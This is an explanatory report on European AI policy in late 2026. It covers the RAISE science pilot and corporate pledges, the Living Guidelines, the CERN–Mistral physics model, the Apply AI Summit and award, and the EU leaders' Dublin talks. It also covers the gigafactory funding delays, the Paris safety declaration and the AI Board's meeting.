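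The pilot consists mainly of research grants. The Commission based RAISE on five topics in the 2026–27 work programme of Horizon Europe, according to EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025). The pilot's budget is €107 million. Science|Business and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025) mention three parts:

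- €75 million for scientific talent
- €30 million to develop foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, in areas such as materials science and climate change
- €3 million for coordination

These add up to €108 million, so they probably make up the whole pilot, allowing for rounding.

The pilot is small next to what the EU already spends. Horizon Europe had put more than €8 billion into AI since 2021:

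€107 million ÷ €8,000 million = 1.3%

RAISE will therefore matter most if it helps researchers make better use of everything else the EU funds. The Commission also planned to double its yearly AI funding.

A separate €600 million from Horizon Europe is meant to give researchers access to AI gigafactories, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. This could become the most valuable part of RAISE, but no gigafactory exists yet. For now, researchers can apply for a grant or for time at one of the smaller AI factories.

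#### Is it a "CERN for AI"?

RAISE links computing centres that already exist, so EURAXESS's description of it as a "CERN for AI" is misleading. CERN was founded by treaty, spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year and has a machine that few countries could afford alone.

A network is cheaper and quicker to set up, and it suits researchers who need a modest amount of computing time. It is less suited to training a very large model, because processors spread across many cities are a poor substitute for one big cluster.

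RAISE's management and long-term funding were also not yet in place. In June 2026 the Commission was looking for academics to advise it on research priorities, governance and benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board*. The Commission hopes to fund RAISE from the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

### The pledges

The European Commission had been planning the pledging scheme for a year. Its factsheet *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) listed a "pledge campaign with key AI stakeholders" as the main action for businesses.

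The first seven organisations to take part were the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind. Others can still join. The Brussels Times reported that participants could offer AI models, computing capacity, cloud services, software licences, data, money, training, scholarships or fellowships. It did not report what each organisation had offered, or how much. Elsevier announced its pledge that day in *Elsevier Commits to Accelerate AI-Driven Science Across Europe* (2026).

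The table shows what each organisation would be well placed to give and how it might benefit. These are examples, not the actual pledges.

| Organisation | What it does | What it could give | How it might benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Danish foundation that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk | Grants, fellowships | Better research in fields where its company works |
| Nvidia | American chipmaker | Computing time, training | Scientists who learn to use its chips and software |
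| Elsevier | Scientific publisher and database company | Articles, data, research tools | Universities that later subscribe |
| Sanofi | French drugmaker | Data from drug research | New discoveries and future employees |
| Frontiers | Swiss open-access publisher | Articles, data | More authors, who often pay to publish |
| Mistral | French AI developer | Models, engineers' time | Laboratories that become customers |
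| Google DeepMind | London-based AI developer that Google's parent company owns | Models, computing time | More users of Google's products |

#### What counts as going beyond commercial interest?

Organisations have to show sustained support for AI in science "beyond their direct commercial interests", in The Brussels Times' words. This requirement should exclude a short free trial that turns into a paid subscription, but it is harder to apply to support that also benefits the organisation in the long term. If Nvidia trained 1,000 doctoral students to use its chips, the students would learn something useful and Nvidia would probably sell more chips.

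Few companies would take part if they could gain nothing, so it is better to judge their gifts by whether researchers can use them without being tied to the company. Data in an open format would easily pass this test. Cloud credits that expire after a year might not, because a laboratory that has built its software around one company's cloud may find it expensive to leave.

The value of such gifts is also easy to exaggerate. Suppose a publisher gives 1,000 researchers a tool with a list price of €500 a year. At list price the gift is worth €500,000 a year, but the publisher may spend very little to provide it, and many of the researchers would never have bought it. The number of people who used the tool would be more informative than its list price.

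#### Can anyone enforce a pledge?

The scheme's main safeguard is an annual review. The Commission plans to present the pledges and their progress at future AI in Science Summits. The Brussels Times mentioned no penalty for organisations that fall short, so the main pressure on them would be public embarrassment.

That pressure depends on how precise the pledges are. A company that promises to "support European science" can report success every year, but anyone could check whether it had kept a promise to provide, for example, a million hours of processor time by the end of 2027, open to any university in the EU.

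A pledge could be legally binding, but a public announcement is usually not enough. In Ireland, a promise to give something for nothing normally has to be in a formal deed before a court will enforce it, and in Germany it generally has to be notarised. It would be more practical for a company to sign a contract with the university or computing centre receiving its help. The contract could specify the amount, the dates and what happens if the company withdraws.

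#### Could researchers become dependent on the donors?

In response to this concern, the Commission says the pledges should complement public research funding. That is reasonable as long as public money pays for what researchers cannot do without. But RAISE's public budget is small, and a large technology company could easily match the €30 million for foundation models. A field that relied on one company's computing power would be vulnerable if that company lost interest.

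The terms matter as much as the amount. AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, is a very useful tool for scientists, but Google DeepMind decided when and how they could use it. The company published the model in May 2024 without releasing its code, and many scientists complained that they could not check the work or build on it. The company released the code six months later, for non-commercial use.

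Five of the seven organisations are European, so the scheme does more than bring American technology into European laboratories. But Nvidia and Google DeepMind are among the best placed of the seven to provide the computing power and advanced models that European researchers lack. This supports Caron's argument for European infrastructure, because researchers can accept donations more safely if they have an alternative.

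### The Hub, the Forum and the Observatory

The three websites are the part of the launch that researchers can use most easily. The RAISE Hub is meant to be a single place to find people, data, computing power and expertise, according to *RAISE Hub* (2026) by EGI, a federation of computing centres that serve researchers. A researcher who finds a supercomputer on the Hub would normally still have to apply to whoever runs it for time on the machine.

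The RAISE Forum is a place for discussion, where working groups collect comments from other researchers. RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* group, for example, is asking how AI could make research more transparent and reproducible, how researchers should validate AI methods, and how the law should develop. These are broad questions, and the group will be more useful if it turns them into specific advice, such as what a scientist should publish alongside an AI-assisted result.

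The third site, the RAISE Observatory, helps collect information about AI in European science. Its name is similar to that of the AI Observatory in the Apply AI Strategy.

### What changed in the Living Guidelines?

The Commission calls its guidelines on generative AI in research "living" because it keeps revising them. The October 2026 version came only five months after the previous one and was the most extensive revision so far, according to the European Commission's *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research updated* (2026). The main changes were:

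- **AI agents.** The guidelines now include advice on using them.
- **Peer review.** They give more detailed advice to scientists who assess each other's work.
- **Funding proposals.** They clarify and expand the advice on using AI to evaluate applications for grants.

Agents make it even harder for scientists to check AI's work. A scientist who asks a chatbot to summarise an article can compare the summary with the original. An agent might clean a dataset, choose a statistical test and write the code, making dozens of small decisions that nobody sees. The scientist is still accountable for the result, so they need a way to check those decisions.

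The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) describe confidentiality as "non-negotiable". It matters most in peer review and grant evaluation, where a reviewer who pastes an unpublished proposal into a commercial chatbot may be giving another scientist's ideas to the company that runs it.

The guidelines are not binding, and laws and the rules of universities and funders take precedence over them. A researcher who ignores the guidelines can be penalized only if doing so also breaks one of those laws or rules. The guidelines' influence will depend on whether universities and funders include them in their own requirements.

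They also begin more cautiously than the "AI first" policy in the Apply AI Strategy, saying that researchers should always consider whether AI is "the right and best tool" for a task. Virginia Dignum wanted something similar from the strategy for industry.

#### Is "responsible use" possible?

Some researchers reject the idea behind the guidelines. A week before the summit, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, argued that responsible use of generative AI was "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. Its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) cited the technology's environmental harm, exploitation of workers, extraction of data, concentration of power and role in surveillance. The lab considered refusing to use generative AI a valid choice for a scientist.

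The guidelines allow that choice, and the Commission acknowledges some of the same concerns in them. It warns that proprietary tools can be closed and expensive, that a few companies own much of the technology, and that Europe could lose critical technology and intellectual property.

But this answers only part of the objection, because the guidelines mostly help scientists decide whether and how to use AI for a particular task. The lab objects to how companies build and run the technology, which scientists cannot fix by disclosing which chatbot they used. The lab's statement was about generative AI in general, so it is not direct criticism of the summit or the pledges.

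### What are CERN and Mistral planning to build?

CERN and Mistral want to build a "Large Physics Model", which CERN describes as the first foundation model for collider physics. They would train it on billions of simulated proton collisions in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest particle accelerator.

When protons collide, they produce new particles that leave signals in the detectors around them. Physicists work backwards from the signals to the particles. They now use a chain of specialised algorithms, where one might find a particle's track and another might measure its energy. A foundation model could learn the whole chain at once. CERN also wants it to flag unexpected signals and evaluate designs for future detectors.

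Simulations are useful for training because physicists know exactly which particles they put in, so they can check the model's answers. But no simulation is perfect, and a model could learn its errors along with the physics, so physicists will have to test the model carefully on real collisions.

CERN stores about one exabyte, or a million terabytes, of data from LHC experiments. That figure is not the size of the training set, which CERN described only as billions of simulated events. CERN did not say how large the model would be.

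Press reports differ on what the model is for. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reported that it would replace the specialised algorithms, whereas CERN more cautiously said foundation models could build on existing methods. Nikhef wrote that such models would also learn from publications and theory to answer questions about physics, which sounds more like a chatbot for physicists than the model CERN announced.

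The partners have signed only a statement of intent, and Reuters reported that they disclosed no timetable or budget. CERN expects to start running an upgraded LHC around 2030, with ten times as many collisions. A model that could analyse them faster or more accurately would be most useful if it were ready by then.

#### Will other scientists be able to use it?

Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said the partnership would produce AI capabilities that could "serve the whole physics community and be shared". Mistral is known for open-weight models, which others can download and run. Both are good signs, but neither commits the partners to releasing this model. Physicists would need the weights, and preferably the training data and code, to check the model's results independently and keep using it if the partnership ended.

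The Brussels Times reported that the partnership was part of the new pledging scheme, although CERN did not mention the scheme or RAISE in its announcement. If the partnership is a pledge, it shows why the condition about commercial interest is hard to apply. Mistral would help build a tool for basic research, which has little obvious market, but it would also gain experience with unusual scientific data and an association with one of the world's best-known laboratories. Nikhef, which does much of its research at CERN, was already preparing to introduce Mistral's system for its staff.

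## What happened at the Apply AI Summit in Brussels?

The Apply AI Summit on 17 November was a day of short sessions about AI in ten industries and the public sector. Henna Virkkunen hosted it for the Commission and was due to present a new award to three start-ups. The Commission had promised success stories with real economic and social effects, but there is little public evidence of their size. There is also no sign that the Commission announced new funding at the summit.

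### The programme

The European Commission's draft agenda listed an opening panel at the EGG in Brussels, followed by four rounds of parallel sessions. Each round had four 45-minute sessions.

| Start | Subjects of the parallel sessions |
|---|---|
| 11:15 | Energy; public administration; frontier AI (the most advanced models); cybersecurity |
| 14:00 | The AI Act and innovation; robotics; healthcare; environment and climate |
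| 15:00 | The workforce; agriculture and food; media; AI safety |
| 16:15 | Mobility; electronic communications; manufacturing; defence |

The summit marked the first anniversary of the Apply AI Strategy. Eleven of the 16 sessions matched the strategy's ten sectors and the public sector. The other five were about subjects that affect every sector: frontier AI, cybersecurity, the AI Act, the workforce and AI safety.

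On paper, the programme covered more topics than the one at the International AI Summit in Dublin. Defence and safety each had their own session. Workforce issues had 45 minutes, compared with the ten-minute slot that a trade union and an employers' group had shared in Dublin.

Nobody could attend more than a quarter of the sessions, and some of the clashes were awkward. A hospital manager who wanted to know what the AI Act required had to miss the healthcare session, and an electricity company had to choose between the sessions on energy and cybersecurity. The workforce and AI safety sessions also clashed, although the same people might well have wanted to attend both.

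The plans had changed during the year. An earlier description on the Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform included hands-on demonstrations and hackathons, where teams build a prototype in a short time. The Commission's later description doesn't mention hackathons but adds the start-up award, which recognised products that companies had already developed.

In September, Tech.eu's *Apply AI Summit brings Europe’s push for real-world AI adoption to Brussels* (2026) listed start-ups, industrial AI, skills, investment and infrastructure as the summit's main subjects. The Commission sponsored the article, so it is closer to an advertisement than to independent reporting. None of the 16 session titles mentions investment or infrastructure, though speakers may have discussed both in the opening panel or the session on frontier AI.

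### How many people took part?

No final attendance figure appears to be public. The Commission forecast 900 people on site on its event page and "nearly 1,000" in a press release the day before the summit. Registration had closed on 13 November, so the second figure may reflect how many people had signed up. Some of them probably didn't come.

The online figure is even less certain. The European Commission wrote in its press release that the platform would allow another 2,500 people to join, but the event page lists "up to 2 500". The number looks more like a limit on places than an estimate of the audience, so adding the two figures to get an attendance of 3,500 would be a mistake.

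The Commission planned to stream only some of the summit's sessions online. The platform was open from 16 to 20 November, and the Commission presented it as an "Atlas of the European AI Continent" where visitors could learn about European AI projects and talk to people in other sectors.

### The Apply AI Startup Award

The award was for European start-ups and fast-growing young companies (scale-ups) with AI products for the strategy's sectors. The Commission's AI Office ran it with AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI competitions. Ten finalists were to pitch their products, and three would win.

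Some of the rules are unclear, including what made a company "European". This matters for an award connected to technological sovereignty, because a start-up with its office in Lisbon can have most of its investors in California. The number of entries is also unknown, so it is hard to judge how much of an achievement it was to reach the last ten.

It is also unclear what the winners received. An earlier competition shows how much such a prize can be worth. In the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing time, according to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland. An even split would give each of them:

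€1 million ÷ 4 = €250,000

8 million hours ÷ 4 = 2 million hours

AI-BOOST led that competition too, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, which also mentions a fifth start-up and a third supercomputer. The winners had a year to use the computing time to develop large AI models. The Grand Challenge therefore supported work the companies had yet to do. The 2026 award was at least partly for commercial success they had already achieved, so its main benefits may have been publicity and an introduction to customers.

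One of the three winners was blueOASIS, a Portuguese company that makes underwater listening systems. Virkkunen gave the award to its chief executive, Guilherme Beleza Vaz, and Alves (2026) reported it the next day in *Startup portuguesa blueOASIS vence Prémio Europeu Apply AI em Bruxelas*. It is unclear who the other two winners were.

The jury singled out blueOASIS for its commercial traction and its strategic impact on climate, energy, electronic communications, security and defence. These criteria favour a product with many possible uses, but they are less suited to judging whether it works well for any one of them, which would take a technical test.

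### Does the winning product work?

The company's product, Hydrotwin, combines underwater microphones, internet-connected sensors and AI. The microphones are passive, meaning they don't send out sound as active sonar does. The software tries to work out what made a sound, such as a whale or a ship, and where it came from.

A common way to locate a sound is to compare when it reaches different microphones. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. If a ship's engine noise reaches one microphone 0.2 seconds before another, the ship is about 300 metres closer to the first:

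1,500 m/s × 0.2 s = 300 m

One pair of microphones gives a range of possible positions, and more microphones narrow that range. The AI is most useful for recognising the source, because a recording may contain waves, rain, several ships and an animal at once.

Alves says this information has uses including environmental monitoring, maritime security, offshore energy, and protecting underwater power and telecoms cables. The company has installed dozens of systems in Portugal and abroad. It is mobilising more than €9 million in projects and investment, and expects to create 15 jobs on Faial, the Azores island where it has its headquarters.

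All of these figures appear to come from the company. They suggest that organisations are willing to install Hydrotwin, but they don't measure its accuracy. The €9 million combines projects with investment, so it isn't a sales figure, and some of it may be public money or funding that the company has yet to secure.

Good evidence would include how many sounds the system misses, how often it raises a false alarm and how far off its locations are. This should be fairly easy to measure for large ships, because most of them broadcast their position by radio and the company could compare those positions with the system's estimates. It is harder for whales, because experts have to label the recordings and may disagree.

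False alarms matter a lot when the event is rare. Suppose 10,000 ships a year pass over a cable and ten of them drag an anchor near it. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others sounds very accurate. But it would produce about 100 false alarms:

9,990 × 0.01 = about 100

9 ÷ (9 + 100) = 8%

Only about one alarm in twelve would be real. That could still be worthwhile if a coastguard officer can check an alarm in two minutes, but not if each check means sending out a boat. These numbers are invented, but a buyer would need the real ones to decide whether Hydrotwin is worth the money. A buyer would also need a price to judge the claim that the system is cheap, and Alves doesn't give one.

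Hydrotwin is a useful example in the debate about whether Europe should concentrate on adopting AI or on building its own advanced models, however accurate the product is. Recognising underwater sounds probably doesn't require a very large model, so a small European company can develop a product that does it without waiting for a gigafactory. The same may be true of many other industrial uses of AI.

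### What did the success stories show?

The draft agenda lists the session topics but not the products or projects that speakers would present as success stories. Hydrotwin is the only deployment connected to the day whose scale is known even roughly, and Alves reports no measured results for it. It is unclear whether the other presentations included measured results.

An organisation thinking about buying AI would need to know what things were like before it was introduced, what changed and how much it cost. If a factory reports that AI cut its defects by 30%, for example, a buyer should ask whether the factory also bought new machines that year. The buyer should also ask who measured the change, because both the supplier and the manager who chose the product would like it to look successful.

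Even well-measured success stories show only that something can work, not how often it does, because the organisers choose the projects that went well. If ten hospitals try a system and two benefit, the organisers can truthfully present both as successes. The eight failures might be more useful to the next hospital, particularly if they had a common cause such as poor data or staff who had no time for training.

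This is a concern in Europe, where only about a fifth of the firms using generative AI had seen benefits from it, according to the survey Euronews reported. A session on failed projects would have suited a summit about adoption, but none of the session titles suggests there was one.

### What did the Commission announce?

The Commission's press release was about the summit itself and included no new funding or programmes. Virkkunen may have announced something in her keynote, but no separate announcement from that day has been found. The table shows what is known.

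| Item | New money? | New instrument? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply AI Startup Award | Unclear, because the prize is unknown | Yes, although the Commission had announced it before the summit |
| Online platform | None announced | No, it was already part of the plans for the month |
| Apply AI Strategy | None announced | No, this was a restatement of the 2025 plan |

The award is therefore the only clearly new item, and it is small. The Commission called it the "first edition", so it presumably plans more. A later edition would be a good time to report what happened to the first three winners.

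Other business in Brussels that week was separate from the summit. On 16 November the Commission asked for comments on a draft questionnaire to help some users of high-risk AI assess its effects on fundamental rights. The AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act, met on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

### How did companies and critics judge it?

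There is very little independent comment on the summit. The clearest reaction comes from Vaz, whose company won an award. He said the award would speed up the company's expansion abroad and showed that AI for the ocean was a priority for Europe's technological autonomy. Faster expansion is plausible, since a small company can use a Commission award to reassure foreign customers. But a prize for one company doesn't show that the ocean is a priority, because it doesn't commit the Commission to spending anything on it.

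The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, scheduled its annual summit in Brussels for 16 November, the day before the Apply AI Summit, according to the European Commission's website for the Apply AI Alliance. This made it easy for its members to attend both. It is not clear whether DIGITAL SME repeated its complaint about EU funding for foreign AI at the Apply AI Summit, or what it thought of the event.

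On 18 November, a group of technologists and economists called on the EU to set aside money for AI in its 2028–2034 budget. They included the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion, and the chief executives of ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and Lovable, a Swedish company whose AI builds software, according to Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026).

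Their appeal concerned one of the subjects missing from the session titles, though it was not a review of the summit. The Apply AI Strategy draws its funding from general EU programmes. A dedicated allocation would protect money for AI from competing demands, but would also make it harder to move if another need became more urgent. Virkkunen could not have granted the request at the summit, because the member states must unanimously agree to the EU's long-term budget and the European Parliament must consent to it.

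## Which decisions on European AI fell outside the month's programme?

Governments and EU bodies held several important AI talks in these weeks that were not part of European AI Innovation Month. Nine governments signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris, the EU's national leaders discussed AI in Dublin, and the AI Board met in Brussels the day after the month ended. Only the AI Board's meeting has a documented link to the month. The talks settled relatively little, and the national leaders postponed deciding who should pay.

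| Date in 2026 | Event | Who was behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Promises on testing, accountability and incident reports |
| 13 November | Leaders' meeting, Dublin | The 27 national leaders | A return to the subject in February 2027 |
| 18 November | AI Board, Brussels | Member states' representatives | New rules for choosing the Board's chair |
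| 18 November | Budget appeal | Researchers and company founders | A request for reserved AI money |
| 30 November | Industrial AI blueprint | The Commission's special envoy | Ten proposals, which the Commission is reviewing |

### What did the EU's leaders agree on AI?

The leaders met at the Convention Centre Dublin on 13 November. António Costa chaired the meeting and Micheál Martin hosted it. About 50 European leaders had met there the day before for the European Political Community summit, as Stanciuc reported. The Department of the Taoiseach organised the leaders' meeting, and its informal format was meant to support "open political discussion and strategic reflection", according to the Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*. Such meetings normally end without the formal conclusions of a regular summit.

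Costa gave the leaders a two-part agenda: first, how Europe could become a "leading and sovereign player" in AI, and then AI's risks and international cooperation on the most advanced systems. Carolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*, saw in this a wider tension in EU policy between the desire for companies that can compete with the market leaders and growing concern about safety.

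The leaders were due to discuss Europe's position in the global AI industry with Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, was to join the talks on safety, cybersecurity and jobs. Mensch's company would gain from public investment in European AI, but the leaders had also invited a prominent critic of the technology, which the organisers of Ireland's own summit had not done a month earlier.

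According to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026), a note prepared for the leaders described Europe's dependence on providers based elsewhere for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. The note linked a stronger European industry to investment, new infrastructure and affordable clean energy.

The leaders had a recent example of the risks of dependence, although it concerned satellites rather than AI. In October, Elon Musk's SpaceX had throttled Ukraine's drones, which Volodymyr Zelensky said left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. Carolan noted that a planned European alternative to SpaceX's Starlink network was not expected until 2029.

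In the second part, the leaders discussed AI's effects on fundamental rights, children, democracy, labour markets and competition, as well as cybersecurity. Costa said afterwards that an AI strategy could not succeed without trust.

#### Agreement on direction, but not on money

The leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation. Costa wanted faster adoption, fewer critical dependencies and more public and private money, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He said the EU's next long-term budget would be decisive, particularly the Commission's proposed European Competitiveness Fund.

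Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion, but reports differed on what the money was for. Xinhua described it as the cost of technological sovereignty in general, whereas trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reported it as the investment needed to make the EU competitive in AI, for instance through more computing power and its own leading models. Under Xinhua's description, some of the money could go to satellites or quantum computers, which would leave less for AI.

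Von der Leyen expected the money to come from private investors and the next EU budget, but the leaders' account did not specify how they would divide the cost. Private investors would have to provide most of it. In 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for everything the EU does from 2028 to 2034, so the full sum would take up about a quarter:

€500 billion ÷ €2,000 billion = 25%

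She promised a financing proposal for the next meeting. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted faster decisions and more investment, and said European AI companies should have access to computing power, capital and customers in Europe. Access to customers is the most sensitive of these. Governments can easily provide it by favouring European suppliers in public contracts, but this would be awkward for a country like Ireland, which hosts many American companies. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, arranged to host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December.

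The leaders' only reported agreement on a concrete step concerned Ukraine, which was added to the agenda after American envoys flew to Dublin to meet Zelensky. Costa said the leaders had agreed on a European team for peace talks, but the European Council's own summary called the line-up a proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin* (2026).

On AI, they agreed mainly to continue discussions. They will return to the subject on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium, and AI's effects on society will be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit that year.

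### Why had the gigafactory plan stalled?

The gigafactories stalled mainly because the EU asked private companies to commit billions before governments had agreed on their own share. Stanciuc attributed the delay to a dispute between member states over how much of the 2028–2034 budget should go to competitiveness.

The plan had grown while it waited. Under InvestAI, a programme to attract €200 billion for AI, the Commission had promised €20 billion for gigafactories, at a time when it planned five. It raised the number to seven after strong interest from companies in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, and the expected total rose to about €30 billion. The average per site changed much less:

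€20 billion ÷ 5 = €4 billion

€30 billion ÷ 7 = about €4.3 billion

The EU and national governments are supposed to provide €10 billion of the new €30 billion total, and private investors the other €20 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion had been committed when the competition opened on 30 July.

The timing makes this harder. The Commission wants the sites to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), but the EU's current long-term budget ends in December 2027. A consortium would have to borrow and start building under the current budget, then rely on the next for much of its public income. Public authorities plan to support the sites by buying computing time, and before lending, a bank would want to know how much they will buy and for how many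 years.

This probably helps explain why the Commission received 76 expressions of interest but no bids before it extended the deadline in October. Expressing interest takes a company little effort, but a bid requires partners, a site, an electricity connection and a credible plan to pay for them. It is unclear how many bids arrived by the new deadline of 3 December.

Von der Leyen spoke in Dublin the day after the original deadline passed. She still presented the seven sites and the €30 billion as the plan.

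#### What would the delay cost Europe?

Each site would be roughly four times as powerful as the largest data centre operating in the EU when bidding opened, and together they would more than double the EU's computing capacity for AI, according to Stan. European developers who need that capacity before 2028 will have to rent it elsewhere, often from American cloud companies.

Europe would still depend on American companies for the chips in its gigafactories. If each chip cost €30,000, a round number for illustration, the 100,000 chips in one gigafactory would cost €3 billion, about 70% of the average budget for a site. Europe would gain control over who uses the computers and which law applies to them, but much of the money would go to the United States.

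### The appeal for a separate AI budget

Yann LeCun, Philippe Aghion and a group of company founders were trying to influence the same budget negotiations when they asked on 18 November for money to be reserved for AI. They warned that Europe could not "sleep through the AI revolution" (Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026)).

This request makes sense now because the EU sets its long-term budget only once every seven years. AI spending that loses out in these negotiations may have to wait for a later revision or compete for money within other programmes. The gigafactories already depend on money that governments have only promised to discuss, and a company can plan a data centre more easily if it knows how much money will be available in 2030.

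Some signatories run AI companies that could benefit, which is a reason to examine the proposal closely but does not make it wrong. A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as AI. If a hospital buys a new scanner with AI software, the EU could count the whole machine, only the software or neither. A reserved budget gives applicants a reason to call almost anything AI. It also would not guarantee that European companies got the money, an objection the European DIGITAL SME Alliance also made to the Apply AI Strategy.

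Reserving money for AI is politically difficult because it leaves less for farms, poorer regions and defence, all of which have strong supporters among the member states. Costa's position was close to the signatories' but less specific. He wanted the European Competitiveness Fund to support AI, and that fund is also meant to cover other industries.

### What did governments and companies promise in Paris?

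The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security is about preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm. Its signatories approved it on 9 November, four days before the leaders met in Dublin, and the Dutch government published it the next day.

The full list of signatories on Government.nl is short:

- **Governments:** Finland, France and the Netherlands from the EU, plus Bahrain, Canada, Japan, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
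- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face from the United States; Mistral AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs from Europe; and Cohere from Canada.

Only three of the 27 EU member states signed, and Ireland was not among them. The Irish government may not have opposed the text, since Martin had endorsed a declaration on oversight of advanced models at the United Nations in September. The absence of the United States and China is a bigger limitation, because their companies build most of the leading models. Several large American developers signed, but Google and Meta did not, even though Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had given his warning in Dublin less than a month earlier.

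#### The three commitments

The signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, especially those involving cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. This could be very useful, because two laboratories that test a model in different ways may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

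They also promised clearer responsibility. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They are also to be able to shut a model down, even during training or when only their own staff are using it. Governments acknowledged that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

Finally, they committed to sharing information and giving early warning of serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, so that an engineer who sees a dangerous test result could report it without losing their job.

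Some of these promises are firmer than others. The commitment to shut-down mechanisms is fairly clear and resembles the "safety brakes" that Microsoft's president recommended in Dublin. But it covers only operations within a developer's control, and a company cannot switch off copies of a model that others have downloaded. Developers merely "acknowledge" the related risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, and they support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

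The declaration also has no deadlines, budget or penalties. It overlaps with EU law, since the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It could therefore have more effect in countries without such a law, if their governments act on it.

#### How is this different from the Dublin Declaration?

The Dublin Declaration also has "safe" in its title, but its most distinctive promise is to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. The concern in Paris was what the most advanced models might do, whoever makes them.

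Sovereignty and safety can conflict as aims. A model built entirely in Europe could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and a European hospital using a thoroughly tested American model would still depend on an American company. Governments that want sovereignty have a reason to replace foreign developers, but if they also want safety they need those developers to cooperate, because models are hard to test properly without access.

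The signatories in Paris acknowledged earlier work, including a summit in Seoul, a G7 meeting in Evian and a UN Security Council session on 23 September. They did not mention European AI Innovation Month or the Dublin summit that opened it.

### What did the AI Board do on 18 November?

The AI Board, made up of one representative from each of the 27 member states, helps national governments apply the AI Act in the same way. Without such coordination, regulators in two countries might reach opposite conclusions about whether the same recruitment software is legal. The Board advises the Commission and national authorities and can issue opinions, but it cannot fine a company or change the law.

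Ireland chaired the Board's tenth meeting because it held the Council presidency. According to the European Commission, the meeting opened with remarks on European AI Innovation Month and the previous day's Apply AI Summit. The Commission reported that the summit had shown a "high level of interest" in AI, but did not connect the summit with any of the Board's decisions.

Most of the meeting consisted of updates. Members discussed recent incidents and advances in AI, including the automation of AI research itself. The Commission presented work on helping small companies use European AI and on testing self-driving vehicles on real roads. A co-author gave an overview of the Transformative AI Strategy for Europe, a separate document.

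National governments then compared their progress in applying the Act. They had to appoint the authorities that check products on the market, enforce the bans, and set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. This work affects companies more directly than a summit does, since a start-up can't use a sandbox until its government sets one up.

The Board also heard from two other bodies created under the Act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Scientific Panel of independent experts, and Laura Lazaro Cabrera co-chairs the Advisory Forum, which represents interested groups such as companies and civil society.

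In the clearest decision, the Board's members endorsed new rules under which they will elect a chair for two years, starting with the next meeting, expected in early March. Ireland is therefore probably the last country to chair the Board simply because it holds the presidency. A two-year chair will have more time to follow up unfinished work, but small countries may get fewer turns than under a six-month rotation.

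### What did the industrial AI envoy propose?

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI since June, previewed his blueprint for the AI Board and presented it to von der Leyen on 30 November. He had planned to report in March 2027 but released his first recommendations early because AI was advancing so quickly, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

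Snabe argues that Europe can lead where AI meets physical industry, because it already has industrial expertise, good data and a reputation for safety. He chose six priority sectors, all already in the Apply AI Strategy: health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Narrowing the strategy's list makes sense if money and computing power are scarce, but it leaves out culture, telecoms and public administration, among others.

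He proposed ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps to take within 12 months. The initiatives include AI for preventive healthcare and precision agriculture, and a stronger European role in advanced chips. The 12-month steps are the most useful part for anyone who wants to hold the Commission to account, because the Apply AI Strategy had almost no deadlines.

#### How hard would it be to reach 15% of the world's computing power?

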